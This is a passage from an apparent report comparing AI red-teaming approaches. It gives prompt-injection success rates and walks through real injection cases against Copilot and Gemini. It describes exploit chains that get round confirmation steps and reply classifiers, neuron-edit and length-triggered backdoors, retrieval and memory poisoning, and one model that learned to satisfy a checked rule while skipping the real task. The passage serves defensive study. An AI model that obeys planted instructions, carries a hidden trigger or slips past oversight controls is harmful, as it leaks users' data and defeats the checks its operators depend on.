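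Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts, and least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, scored about the same on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded only 4.8% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance to attacks more than its general ability does.

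The concealment requirement makes these rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the language-model judge. Only about a quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed, so its rate of harmful action was roughly four times its 0.5% rate with concealment. The higher figures are more relevant to a company that mainly cares about losing money or data, because the loss occurs even if the agent admits what it did.

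The type of agent mattered too:

- 4.82% of attempts succeeded against agents that use tools;
- 3.13% succeeded against agents that operate a computer;
- 2.51% succeeded against coding agents.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because the coding scenarios used real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training more closely. This doesn't mean coding agents are generally safer. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried handwritten attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 working in a web browser, and none of 140 succeeded. On a separate benchmark for coding agents, where the hostile text was in files that teach an agent new skills, handwritten attacks on the same models succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban argues that developers have hardened the models mainly for the browser, where attackers have concentrated.

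### The benchmark and its limits

Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 of the successful attacks for a benchmark that covers all 41 behaviours, taking up to nine for each combination of model and behaviour. They published the software but withheld most of the attacks, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request.

They ran these attacks again on the 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% against its successor Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the strongest model, worked 44% to 81% of the time against the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus.

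Scores on the benchmark therefore depend heavily on which models its attacks originally succeeded against. Of these attacks, 344 came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from Opus, because participants had fewer successes against Opus. A strong model could score well mostly by resisting attacks that had only worked against weak models.

Some successful attacks also failed when the team repeated them on the same model. The participants' successes showed that an attack could work, but not how often. Dziemian and colleagues say repeated runs would be more reliable, but there were too many attempts to repeat them all.

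The organisers describe the competition's success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually have to guess. They also asked for filters to be off, so products that use filters might resist more attacks. But the rates are an upper bound only in the sense that participants had more information than most attackers would. PIMiner's later result shows that a skilled attacker can do far better than the participants' average.

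### One model, several success rates

A success rate depends greatly on what the testers count, as the tests of Claude Opus 4.5 illustrate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for repeated attempts, which come from a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks.

| What the testers counted | Source | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts by competition participants | Dziemian and colleagues | 0.5% |
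| Scenarios with at least one success | Dziemian and colleagues | 35.1% |
| Benchmark attacks that had beaten at least one model | Dziemian and colleagues | 2.5% |
| One very strong attack | The Decoder | 4.7% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | The Decoder | 33.6% |
| At least one success in 100 attempts | The Decoder | 63% |

The first two rows describe the same competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and beat it in 13 of 37 scenarios. The results leave out four scenarios from a pilot round. The rate per attempt shows how much work the average success took, while the rate per scenario shows what share of the different harmful things somebody eventually got the agent to do.

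The success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios with at least one success cannot be calculated from each other. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 324 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in about 80% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 35%. Some scenarios were probably much harder than others, and people did not spread their attempts evenly.

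Confusing the success rate for a single attempt with the rate for repeated attempts can make a weak model look like a strong one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, while the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0%. The two figures look similar, but Sol's rate over 15 attempts was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5.

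Even the models' ranking can change from one test to another. In those results, Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. But TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded slightly more often against Sol than against Luna.

### An email and a calendar invitation

Competitions use simulated tools, whereas the merger attack that Bryan described targets Copilot, a product that people use at work. The employee asks Copilot to summarise the attacker's email and draft a reply. Copilot follows the hidden instruction and searches the mailbox for mentions of the merger. If it finds any, it ends the draft with a misspelt sign-off. The employee sends the reply without noticing the typo, and the attacker learns from it that the merger is real.

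The email leaks only the answer to a yes-or-no question, but that answer could be worth a lot of money. Several of the usual controls would not have stopped it. Copilot had permission to search the mailbox because the employee did. Blocking unknown addresses would not have helped, because the employee had decided to answer the sender. The employee also read the message before sending it. Stopping the assistant from searching other emails while it answers one from outside the company would be more useful, though it would also make the assistant's replies less helpful.

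The calendar case is similar, but the victim didn't have to send anything. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that the security company Miggo had found a way to get private meeting details out of Google Calendar through Gemini, Google's AI assistant. The attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description, which had no effect until the victim asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's schedule and Gemini read the invitation.

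Gemini then wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless answer. The attacker could see the new event under many companies' calendar settings. Google has since fixed the flaw.

*Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Google had a separate model to detect malicious prompts, but it missed this one because the text looked harmless. Summarising meetings and creating events are normal requests for a calendar assistant. The harm came from who had written the request and who could read the result, and neither is obvious from the wording. An application could instead ask the user before writing private information where other people can see it.

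### Injections on the public web

Researchers found both flaws before any known criminal use. To see which prompt injections people are trying in practice, Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. It reported the results in April 2026.

Google's team first searched for phrases that often appear in injections. Most of the matches were harmless, since many were in research papers and articles about prompt injection. The team then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed what was left.

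Some website owners had hidden injections as jokes, to change an assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include extra context. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over their competitors. Some site owners tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a small number of injections meant to steal data and several meant to delete the files on a user's machine, but considered them unsophisticated and unlikely to work.

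Between November 2025 and February 2026, detections in the malicious category rose by 32%. Google's report gives no count, so the rise could be from a very small base. The search also missed most social media, would have missed any injection with unusual wording, and counted attempts rather than victims. The result is good evidence that more people are experimenting, but weak evidence about how much harm they are doing.

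Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several websites, which suggested organised work with shared tools. However, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By August, criminals were developing tools to target AI agents, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026).

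Attackers can also put instructions in the add-ons that agents use. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components, including "skills", which teach an agent how to do a task, and servers that connect agents to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that, among the components that the company had flagged as suspicious, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 26% of the skills and 22% of the servers. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, so a scanner that looks only for malicious code that runs on installation would have missed them.

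### Training, filters and permissions

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt overrides the user and both override anything in a retrieved document. They give the model examples in which the sources conflict and reward it for obeying the higher-ranked one. The model also has to finish the user's task, because otherwise it could stay safe by refusing to read any suspicious email, which would make it useless.

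*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes related training in which a rule, such as a length limit, appeared in the developer's message for 70% of tasks and in the user's message for the rest. A program checked whether the model had followed the rule. With that check alone, the model learned to satisfy the rule while avoiding the real task, so the team added a second judge to check that it had answered the request. This training teaches a model to follow rules from both sources, but it may not teach the model to ignore rules from anyone else.

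Training clearly helps. The drop from 45% to 16% between two generations of Gemini is large, and Opus 5's 2.0% in 15 attempts is very low by the standards of early 2025. But training doesn't create the missing boundary. The 2026 competition included SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injection, and 217 of the benchmark's attacks came from participants' successes against it. That was more than came from successes against GPT-5, even though SecAlign was used in fewer scenarios. Saban's results suggest that resistance learned in one setting may not carry over to another.

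Filters check text before it reaches the model or after it leaves. They are good at catching known attacks, and a company can update them without retraining the model. But one of Bryan's slides sums up the team's experience as "Filters only get you so far". An injection can contain almost any instruction. A filter can look for hate speech, which has recognisable features, but a request to create a calendar event is harmful only in some circumstances. A strict filter will also block articles about prompt injection, as Google's search results show.

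A successful injection can do less when the agent has fewer permissions, so NVIDIA's red team puts its main controls outside the model. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text from deciding what an agent does next. For example, the office assistant could choose its actions from the employee's request alone, before it opens any email. An email could still make the summary wrong, but it could not add a new action. This design makes the assistant less flexible, because employees sometimes want it to do what an email asks, such as sending a supplier a requested form.

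The companies that build these products don't expect to get rid of the problem soon. Google says indirect injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on", and OpenAI compares it to online scams, which keep changing as people learn to recognise them. OpenAI uses its own automated testers to find new attacks and tries to release defences quickly. One attack found this way led to a security update for its Atlas browser.

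Bullwinkel and colleagues are a little more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers exploited widely in the early 2000s. Buffer overflows still exist, but safer design and several layers of defence have made them much harder to exploit. For prompt injection, they think the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. That is still a long way off, because an attack now costs no more than sending an email.

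## Which style finds harmful content, bias and harm to ordinary users?

An AI product can do harm without anybody attacking it. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot once invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers, and the airline ended up in court after a customer relied on it. CSO Online notes that nobody had hacked the system. Rescorla (2026) likewise warns in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI systems can misbehave badly even when nobody is trying to make them.

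Microsoft's AI red team looks for responsible-AI harms, including hateful and biased output, encouragement of self-harm, child abuse content and damage to users' mental health.

People who test through prompts do most of this work. The harm is in what the model produces, so testers have to prompt it and judge its responses. A full-stack tester could check every permission in an airline's chatbot without learning that it makes up refund policies. An adversarial machine-learning researcher might work out how a model picked up a bias, but would still need to look at the model's output to see whether ordinary customers would run into it.

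The name "prompt injection" fits this work badly because some of the harm arises from ordinary requests, such as a grieving customer asking about refunds, with no attempt to break anything. Bryan's slide adds the label "RAI centric", but the same name still covers both hiding instructions in an email and asking an image generator for a picture of a secretary.

Indicator's *How to red team an AI tool for safety* describes how to test consumer products for harm. Testers define the harms to look for, invent users to imitate and build a library of prompts before they start exploring. According to the guide, security testing takes different skills and tools.

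### Two hostile users and two ordinary ones

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that most AI safety research assumes the user is hostile. They describe four responsible-AI cases, two involving hostile users and two involving ordinary ones.

The first is the image-reading model that was easier to jailbreak with a picture than with typed text. The testers, who played a hostile user, blamed insufficient safety training. A tester who only typed would have thought the model fairly safe, so each new kind of input needs its own tests. New inputs can also bring new harms. OpenAI's GPT-4o could handle audio and video. According to the BlueHat India abstract, Microsoft's team had to assess whether it could have a romantic relationship with a user.

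The second case concerned a scammer using a leading language model. The user is the criminal, and the victim is someone else, who may not know that a model is involved. The testers used a jailbreak to get the model to accept the task, gave it information about persuasion and connected it to ordinary speech software. The resulting system could carry on a spoken scam by itself. It was a proof of concept, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no trial of how many people it could fool.

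A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, so it measures harms that somebody has already defined. When models become more persuasive, a red team has to explore what people could do with that ability. Its findings can then help others write new tests.

In the third case, the testers played users in distress. They had a variety of long conversations with a chatbot, and in some they expressed depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm. A single prompt would have been a poor test because a chatbot can respond well to the first message and badly to the tenth. A bad response could harm the user's mental health, and the weakness would again be in the model's safety training.

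Such conversations are not rare. Siva Kumar writes in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that people turn to Microsoft's assistants after losing a pet or when they feel unwell. A badly tested assistant could worsen their distress or give them bad medical advice. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* adds that health questions dominate Copilot use on phones, and that nearly one in five health conversations involve the user's own symptoms.

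Microsoft has since adopted a Sensitive Interactions Policy for products that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users. The policy requires developers to keep a product from acting too much like a person and to set boundaries against emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. Testers can also check a product's replies against the policy.

In the fourth case, the testers acted as average users of an image generator. They wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender.

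Running each prompt 50 times was essential because a single picture could not have shown the bias. One image of a male boss and a female secretary is fine, and the bias appears only if the generator draws them that way nearly every time. Fifty pictures are enough to detect a strong bias but not a weak one. If a generator drew women half the time, their share in a batch of 50 would fall between 36% and 64% about 97% of the time. A generator that drew women 45% of the time would usually look much the same.

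### Frequency, cause and standard

Testers can repeat an attack on a security flaw like the one in Microsoft's video product, explain why it works and say how serious it is. Harmful output is usually harder to assess. Bullwinkel and colleagues list several things that testers may still not know after a prompt produces a harmful reply.

Testers may not know how often a model gives a harmful reply, since its output varies. An attacker can keep trying until something works, but the number of ordinary users harmed depends on how often the model fails and how many people use it. If one in 1,000 conversations with distressed users goes badly, a chatbot that has 200,000 such conversations a month will give a harmful reply in about 200 of them, even if each person tries only once.

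They may also not know the cause. The image generator might have learned its bias from its training pictures or their captions, or the application might have reworded the prompt before passing it on. Each cause needs a different remedy. Without knowing the cause, testers can't easily predict which other prompts will produce the same result, and a developer who blocks the prompt they reported may miss many others that still produce it.

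People also disagree about what counts as harm. Some would want the generator to draw equal numbers of male and female secretaries, while others would want it to match the real workforce, and they would have to choose which country's. The same 50 labelled pictures could pass one standard and fail the other. Testers need a detailed policy to score the output consistently, and Microsoft's red team works with the company's Office of Responsible AI to define the categories.

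Someone still has to choose that policy. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes red teaming as highly subjective, because a company chooses the testers and scenarios based on its predictions about how its model will affect the world. Harms the company did not foresee can then go untested. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) finds that public red-teaming events don't fully solve this, since they let people judge systems already built but not shape those still in development. It calls for a wider discussion of how much safety people can reasonably expect, starting from their everyday experiences of harm.

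According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), most of what the public knows about AI red teaming comes from technology companies' own promotional material. This includes Microsoft's four cases, which the company itself selected for publication. They illustrate kinds of failure but don't show how common each is.

Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) explains that a higher count of harmful replies does not always mean a more dangerous product, because the company may have tested more. Ray's *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe* says that Microsoft's red team passes its findings to a separate measurement team, which evaluates how serious the problem is. Measurement has problems too. Microsoft reports that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in commonly used red-teaming metrics and in tests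 where one AI system judges another's output.

### Experts, languages and local knowledge

A tester without medical training may not notice that a calm, fluent answer is dangerous. Microsoft therefore uses outside specialists as well as its own. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming. It also worked with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

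For many everyday harms, the relevant expertise comes from personal experience rather than academic study. In Computing's *The social engineering of the self*, the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury argues that testing needs people who grew up with a single parent or with same-sex parents, or who speak a minority language, because they can tell whether a model properly describes lives like theirs. By this standard, even a team of excellent security engineers would lack some of the expertise it needs.

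Testing for harmful content is particularly difficult across languages. Siva Kumar says that Microsoft's testers are fluent in 17 languages between them and that 95% speak more than one. The team tested Phi-3.5, a family of small Microsoft models, for harmful output in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Those three all have a lot of written text for a model to learn from, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say the result needs checking in languages that have less.

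Testers need to know what people in each country would consider harmful, because a phrase that is harmless in one country may be a slur or a political threat in another. Translating English test prompts would therefore not be enough. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to redefine harms for different political and cultural settings.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), partly to fill such gaps. Siva Kumar writes that many of the riskiest failures require expertise, languages or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully supply. The programme has two parts. Microsoft has made gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, without directing what they study, and it is building a network of specialists who can take part in its red-team operations.

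The gifts appear to be modest. Pistorius (2026), in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, reports that the University of Washington's share is $25,000, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If every lab received that much, the total would be $450,000. Only some of the money is for work on everyday harms, since NYU's group studies longer-term concerns about highly capable systems and other labs work on cybersecurity. The gifts are also unrestricted, so the labs don't have to test Microsoft products. The specialist network seems more likely than the gifts to improve the team's coverage of languages and regions, if Microsoft recruits enough people from the places it now knows least about.

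Relying more on human judgement also exposes more people to disturbing material. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise red teams to let testers step away from the material when they need to and to provide mental-health support.

### How Microsoft's testing shifted

In 2021 Microsoft's AI red team worked mainly on application security. By 2024 it was devoting a growing share of its operations to looking for responsible-AI harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues show the yearly shares in a bar chart without printing the percentages, so the exact size of the change is unclear.

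The change followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and Microsoft's Bing Chat in February 2023. Products that talk to the public can offend or mislead people in ways that the team's earlier targets mostly could not. These products also connected models to databases and other tools, which created new security risks. The team kept testing for data theft, leaked passwords and ways to run code on a company's servers, so the larger share for safety doesn't show that security problems became less important.

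The team probably carried out few operations in the early years. DIGIT reports 67 in 2024, while Bullwinkel and colleagues count just over 80 from 2021 to October 2024. If both counted the same way, most of the 80 took place in 2024, and a handful of projects could have considerably changed the percentages for 2021 or 2022. The team has kept growing and carried out more than 100 operations in 2025.

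### One team or two?

Microsoft's current team combines two earlier groups. While Siva Kumar's security specialists were attacking AI systems, Forough Poursabzi was leading researchers who studied whether generative AI could harm society. Ray reports that the groups decided they would be stronger together. Siva Kumar told Ray that security and responsible AI are "different facets of the same coin". An older Microsoft post went further, describing security red teaming as one part of a larger responsible-AI effort.

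Rich Harang, a security architect at NVIDIA, defines security more narrowly in *Practical LLM Security* (2024), keeping to standard properties such as confidentiality, integrity and availability. In the slides, Harang calls ethics, fairness and trustworthiness important but not "security" in the sense used in the talk. Harang also writes that jailbreaking is not a security issue "unless you really squint hard".

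This was the scope of one talk, and Harang did not present it as a rule for every red team. A narrow remit still has practical advantages. The question of whether an outsider could read a confidential file usually has a definite answer that security engineers know how to find, but they have no special authority to decide how many secretaries in a set of pictures should be women.

Siva Kumar and Harang differ mainly over whether a security team should care when a jailbreak produces nothing worse than offensive text. Both would presumably treat a jailbreak that deletes a database table as a security failure. In the SC Media column, Siva Kumar calls it a misconception that jailbreaks only get around content filters, and says his team has seen them used to delete database tables. Harang's remark about jailbreaks comes in a part of the talk about models on their own. For a model connected to tools,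 he advises developers to assume that an attacker can control anything the model writes.

The best argument for testing both together is that methods and failures from one also appear in the other. Bryan describes a data theft much like the earlier one that used a script. It began with queries in a language with little training data. The information the application leaked in reply also helped the testers get past a human confirmation step. A tester checking for offensive replies in that language might have noticed the leak without knowing how an attacker could use it.

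One of Harang's examples supports the same argument. A company tells its assistant to refuse any question that mentions a secret project. The assistant answers normally when a user guesses the project's name wrong and refuses when the guess is right, so the refusal confirms the name. A tester who only checked whether the filter blocked the topic would have passed the filter. Harang concludes that such filters are best for moderating content and keeping ordinary users on topic, and that companies should protect secrets by keeping them away from the model.

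Harang's boundary also depends on whether there was an attacker. The talk includes tampered summaries and wrong answers among the problems NVIDIA's testers have found. If a hostile email makes the office assistant give the wrong delivery date, that is an integrity failure, so the security team handles it. If the assistant makes the same mistake without an attack, it falls outside Harang's remit, but the employee still promises the customer the wrong date. A company can limit its security team to that remit as long as someone else is responsible for mistakes that involve no attacker and the two groups share what they find.

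## What does each style miss that another finds?

The three styles need different access to a product and produce different kinds of result.

| | Full-stack security testing | Adversarial machine-learning research | Prompt-injection testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer tested | Everything the product runs on, from developers' machines to hosting | The model and its training data | What goes into the application and what comes out |
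| Access needed | Test accounts, and preferably source code and settings | For poisoning, training data and the means to train a model; for extraction, often just queries | An ordinary account, and a way to send it outside material |
| Skills | Code review, networks, cloud accounts | Machine learning and statistics | Language, persistence, knowledge of the product and of the harm |
| Point in the product's life | Once there is a working system, and after changes to code or settings | While the developer chooses data or a model | From the first working version, and after every change of model or system prompt |
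| Unit of result | A flaw, with proof of what an attacker gains | A measured relationship, such as success rate against number of poisoned documents | A success rate over repeated attempts |
| Typical harm | Stolen data or control of a server | A wrong answer to a chosen input, or a hidden behaviour | Leaked data, an unwanted action or harmful text |
| Who can fix it | The engineers who own the component, or its supplier | Whoever trains the model | The model's developer through training, and the application's developer through permissions and filters |
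| Main blind spot | What the model has learned | The software around the model | Anything that the testers' own inputs don't set off |

Testers' access varies most within adversarial machine learning, where Microsoft's training unit includes both white-box and black-box attacks. Results from different styles also can't be sensibly added or averaged. For example, a company might learn that its search program can open the payroll folder and that a stranger's email changes 18% of summaries.

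### The office assistant, tested three ways

Suppose the company with the office assistant downloaded the model from a supplier and runs it on its own servers. Before launch, the company hires three teams to test the assistant, each using only one style. The example is invented, but each problem in it resembles one that researchers or testers have found.

The full-stack testers start by checking what each account can access. The program that builds the search index reads files through an account that can open every folder, and it doesn't copy the files' access restrictions into the index. The testers sign in as a junior employee, ask about last year's pay review and get an answer from a document the employee isn't allowed to open. NVIDIA's red team has often found this flaw in real applications.

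The prompt-injection testers could have asked the same question, but they would have needed a reason to. In the usual design, which *TRIS* (2026) outlines, the search program scores every document by its similarity to the question and passes only the top few to the model, so a document that resembles none of the test questions never reaches the model. If the index holds 200,000 documents and the assistant retrieves five at a time, 500 questions can retrieve at most 2,500 documents, or 1.25% of the total. Even if the assistant did retrieve the pay review, its answer would look normal, and the testers would recognise the failure only if they knew what that employee was allowed to read.

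The machine-learning researchers would be even less likely to find it, because the search index isn't part of the model. The model worked correctly and answered a question from the documents in its input.

A real flaw in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, was also outside the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the assistant started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but didn't check that the click was genuine. Any other extension in the browser could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated it critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. Because the hostile input was a click, a tester who tried different prompts would probably never have found the flaw.

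At the company, the prompt-injection testers put an email from an invented supplier in a test mailbox. Hidden text in the email tells the assistant to describe the supplier's new bank details as approved. The testers ask the assistant 50 times to summarize the morning's email. Nine of the summaries report the false approval, compared with none in 50 runs without the hidden text.

The full-stack testers would probably have noticed the general risk, because their map shows text from strangers reaching the model. But they would have had no faulty code to report, because the mail server accepted a valid email, the assistant opened a mailbox it was allowed to open, and the summary went to the right employee. Nobody can tell from the code how often this model will follow an instruction in an email.

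The machine-learning researchers might also have predicted the problem, since their field studies prompt injection too, but they tested the model without the application. The nine failures depend on how the application turns an email into text, how it marks that text and what the system prompt contains about suppliers. With a different system prompt, the same email might fail every time or succeed in most runs.

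### An open question about the model

The machine-learning researchers ask whether the downloaded model has a backdoor. They have not established that it does, but recent work gives them good reason to ask.

In November 2026 Microsoft researchers demonstrated a way to plant a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that they changed fewer than ten dormant neurons, parts of a model that rarely activate, so that a trigger made an agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. The trigger could be as ordinary as a change of date, and the agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. Microsoft said it had not seen criminals use the technique. Two days later its AI red team and its Defender security researchers published Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues' *Trained to betray* (2026), which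 discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

The researchers can compare the company's model with the supplier's original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, while implanted neurons appear as large changes in a few places. The comparison requires an original that nobody has tampered with.

They can also scan the model for signs of a backdoor. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that relies on a backdoored model's tendency to memorise its poisoned training examples. The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, and checks whether any of them affects the model as a trigger would, for example by making the output much less random. Testers don't need to know the backdoor's purpose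 to use the scanner. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it needs the model file, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't scan it.

More recently, researchers have suggested having an AI agent inspect the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable agents can identify unusual edits of this kind. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer of the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs, and that catching experimental edits doesn't prove the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Without those rates, a company checking a model can't tell how much a clean scan should reassure it, and it may still not know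 whether the model was tampered with after the researchers have done everything they can.

The other two teams would probably not have raised the question. Full-stack testers could find out who can overwrite the company's copy of the model, but that would not reveal a backdoor already in the supplier's file.

Prompt-injection testers would find a backdoor only if they happened to include its trigger, which might not be a word or phrase. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) covers MetaBackdoor, an experimental attack in which the trigger is the length of the input. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. In one demonstration, the model tried to email out the conversation history in 75% of trials once a conversation passed 700 tokens. Testers who used only short emails would not see this behavior, and those who held long conversations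 might see it without realizing that length was the cause.

While the question remains open, the limits on permissions and network access that full-stack testers recommend would also limit what a backdoor could do.

### How Microsoft's testers combined weaknesses

In the invented test, each team's problem is separate from the others. Bryan's slides describe two operations in which Microsoft's testers combined several weaknesses, some of which might have looked minor to a tester working in only one style.

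The first is the data theft that began with queries in a language with little training data. The target was an assistant that could read data on a device and send text messages, but was supposed to ask the user for confirmation before sending one. The testers deliberately sent faulty queries, and the error responses revealed details of the application's internal functions. Knowing these, they used an indirect injection to run code that called the functions. The application apparently represented the user's approval as a fixed value, which the testers had also extracted, so they could supply the approval themselves. The assistant then sent them private data from the device.

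An engineer who only read the code might have noticed the fixed approval value but considered it low risk, because users weren't supposed to be able to reach it.

With a proper confirmation step, the device's own software, which the model can't control, would have shown the user the actual message and recipient and accepted approval only for that message. The leak and the injection would still have worked, but the data would have stayed on the device unless the user approved sending it.

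Microsoft's later operations suggest that weak confirmation steps are common. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) draws on 12 months of testing agents and reports that testers exploited these steps more consistently than any other kind of failure. Sometimes they split a harmful task into stages that each looked too harmless to need review. At other times they relied on consent fatigue, in which users see so many requests that they stop reading them. Microsoft advises developers to trigger confirmation by fixed rules and to describe the action from the underlying tool request, since an agent's own description can mislead. Consent fatigue could still defeat such a step, so developers should also keep requests rare.

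The same article helps explain why the leak mattered so much. A leaked system prompt is mostly embarrassing for an ordinary chatbot, but an agent's prompt can reveal the names of its tools and its rules for asking permission, which lets an outsider plan an attack almost as if they had the source code. Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking.

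In the second operation, the testers targeted an assistant inside a company's network. The assistant remembered earlier prompts and had a tool for writing and running code, and a classifier checked its replies. The testers used a jailbreak to get the remembered prompts, then used the code tool to send them to an outside server. The data never had to appear in a reply, where the classifier would have caught it.

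Most of the parts were working as intended, since a memory feature is supposed to recall prompts and a code tool is supposed to run code. Someone testing only the chat window might have seen the classifier block a reply and concluded that the defence worked. A full-stack tester would probably have reported the open network connection, but without the jailbreak they might not have been able to show that anything valuable could leave through it.

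Blocking outbound connections from the environment where the code ran would have broken the second chain. Better safety training might also have stopped this jailbreak, but the testers could have looked for another. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Malice in Agentland* that even without open network access, an agent could still delete data, change permissions or send secrets through an approved email tool.

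Outside Microsoft, the company Rein Security reported a similar chain in a large retailer's shopping assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the chain began with an indirect injection through a feature that compares products using outside websites, then exposed internal instructions and tool details. It ended with the researchers running code on the systems behind the assistant and finding access keys in the mobile app's traffic. The main way in was the ordinary search field, which had weaker filtering than the chat window. Someone who tested only the chat window would have overestimated the retailer's filtering.

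Rein Security argues that companies should monitor what their agents do, because tools that inspect only prompts and replies miss the actions in between. It has a commercial interest in that argument, and it withheld the retailer's name, so outsiders can't check the details. Still, Microsoft's second operation supports the same point, because the data left by a route the reply classifier didn't cover.

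### Poisoned documents and poisoned training data

Some weaknesses don't clearly belong to any one style, often because two different attacks have similar names. The *Summary* of Microsoft's revised training module lists data poisoning under adversarial machine learning. A manager who hears that someone has "poisoned" the office assistant's documents might therefore call the machine-learning team. That team would find nothing wrong with the model, because a poisoned document changes only what the model reads.

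An attacker must be able to add to the search index to plant such a document, but doesn't need access to training. Deleting the document and any copies ends the attack, whereas a company with a poisoned model may have to retrain or replace it.

*TRIS* cites PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack that had a success rate above 90% with five poisoned documents for each targeted question. The number of documents needed grows with the number of questions, so an attacker who wants to change the answers to 100 questions would need about 500. A backdoor in the model is harder to plant, but it can affect any request that contains the trigger.

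Prompt-injection testers seem best suited to test for poisoned retrieval documents, because they already place hostile text where the assistant will read it. But they would need to check whether the assistant's answer is true, as well as whether it obeyed a command. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents an attack that uses a single document written as if it were an update to existing knowledge, with no direct instruction. In the office assistant, such a document might falsely announce that a supplier now needs ten weeks to deliver. The assistant would repeat the claim without obeying any command, so testers who checked only for obeyed commands would count the run as safe.

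The full-stack testers should check who can write to the index and whether the company records where each document came from. If neither they nor the machine-learning team takes responsibility, one false document can mislead every employee who asks about the subject, as long as it stays in the index. The machine-learning team might retrain a model that works correctly and leave the false document in place.

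### Instructions saved in an agent's memory

An agent's memory is a store of notes from earlier tasks that the application can later add to the model's input. In memory poisoning, as Microsoft defines it, an outsider puts unauthorised instructions or "facts" in this store, and the assistant then treats them as the user's own preferences. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also lists the attack. Despite its name, the attack doesn't change the model's learned weights.

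TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives an example from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Text hidden from human visitors names a company as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends that company.

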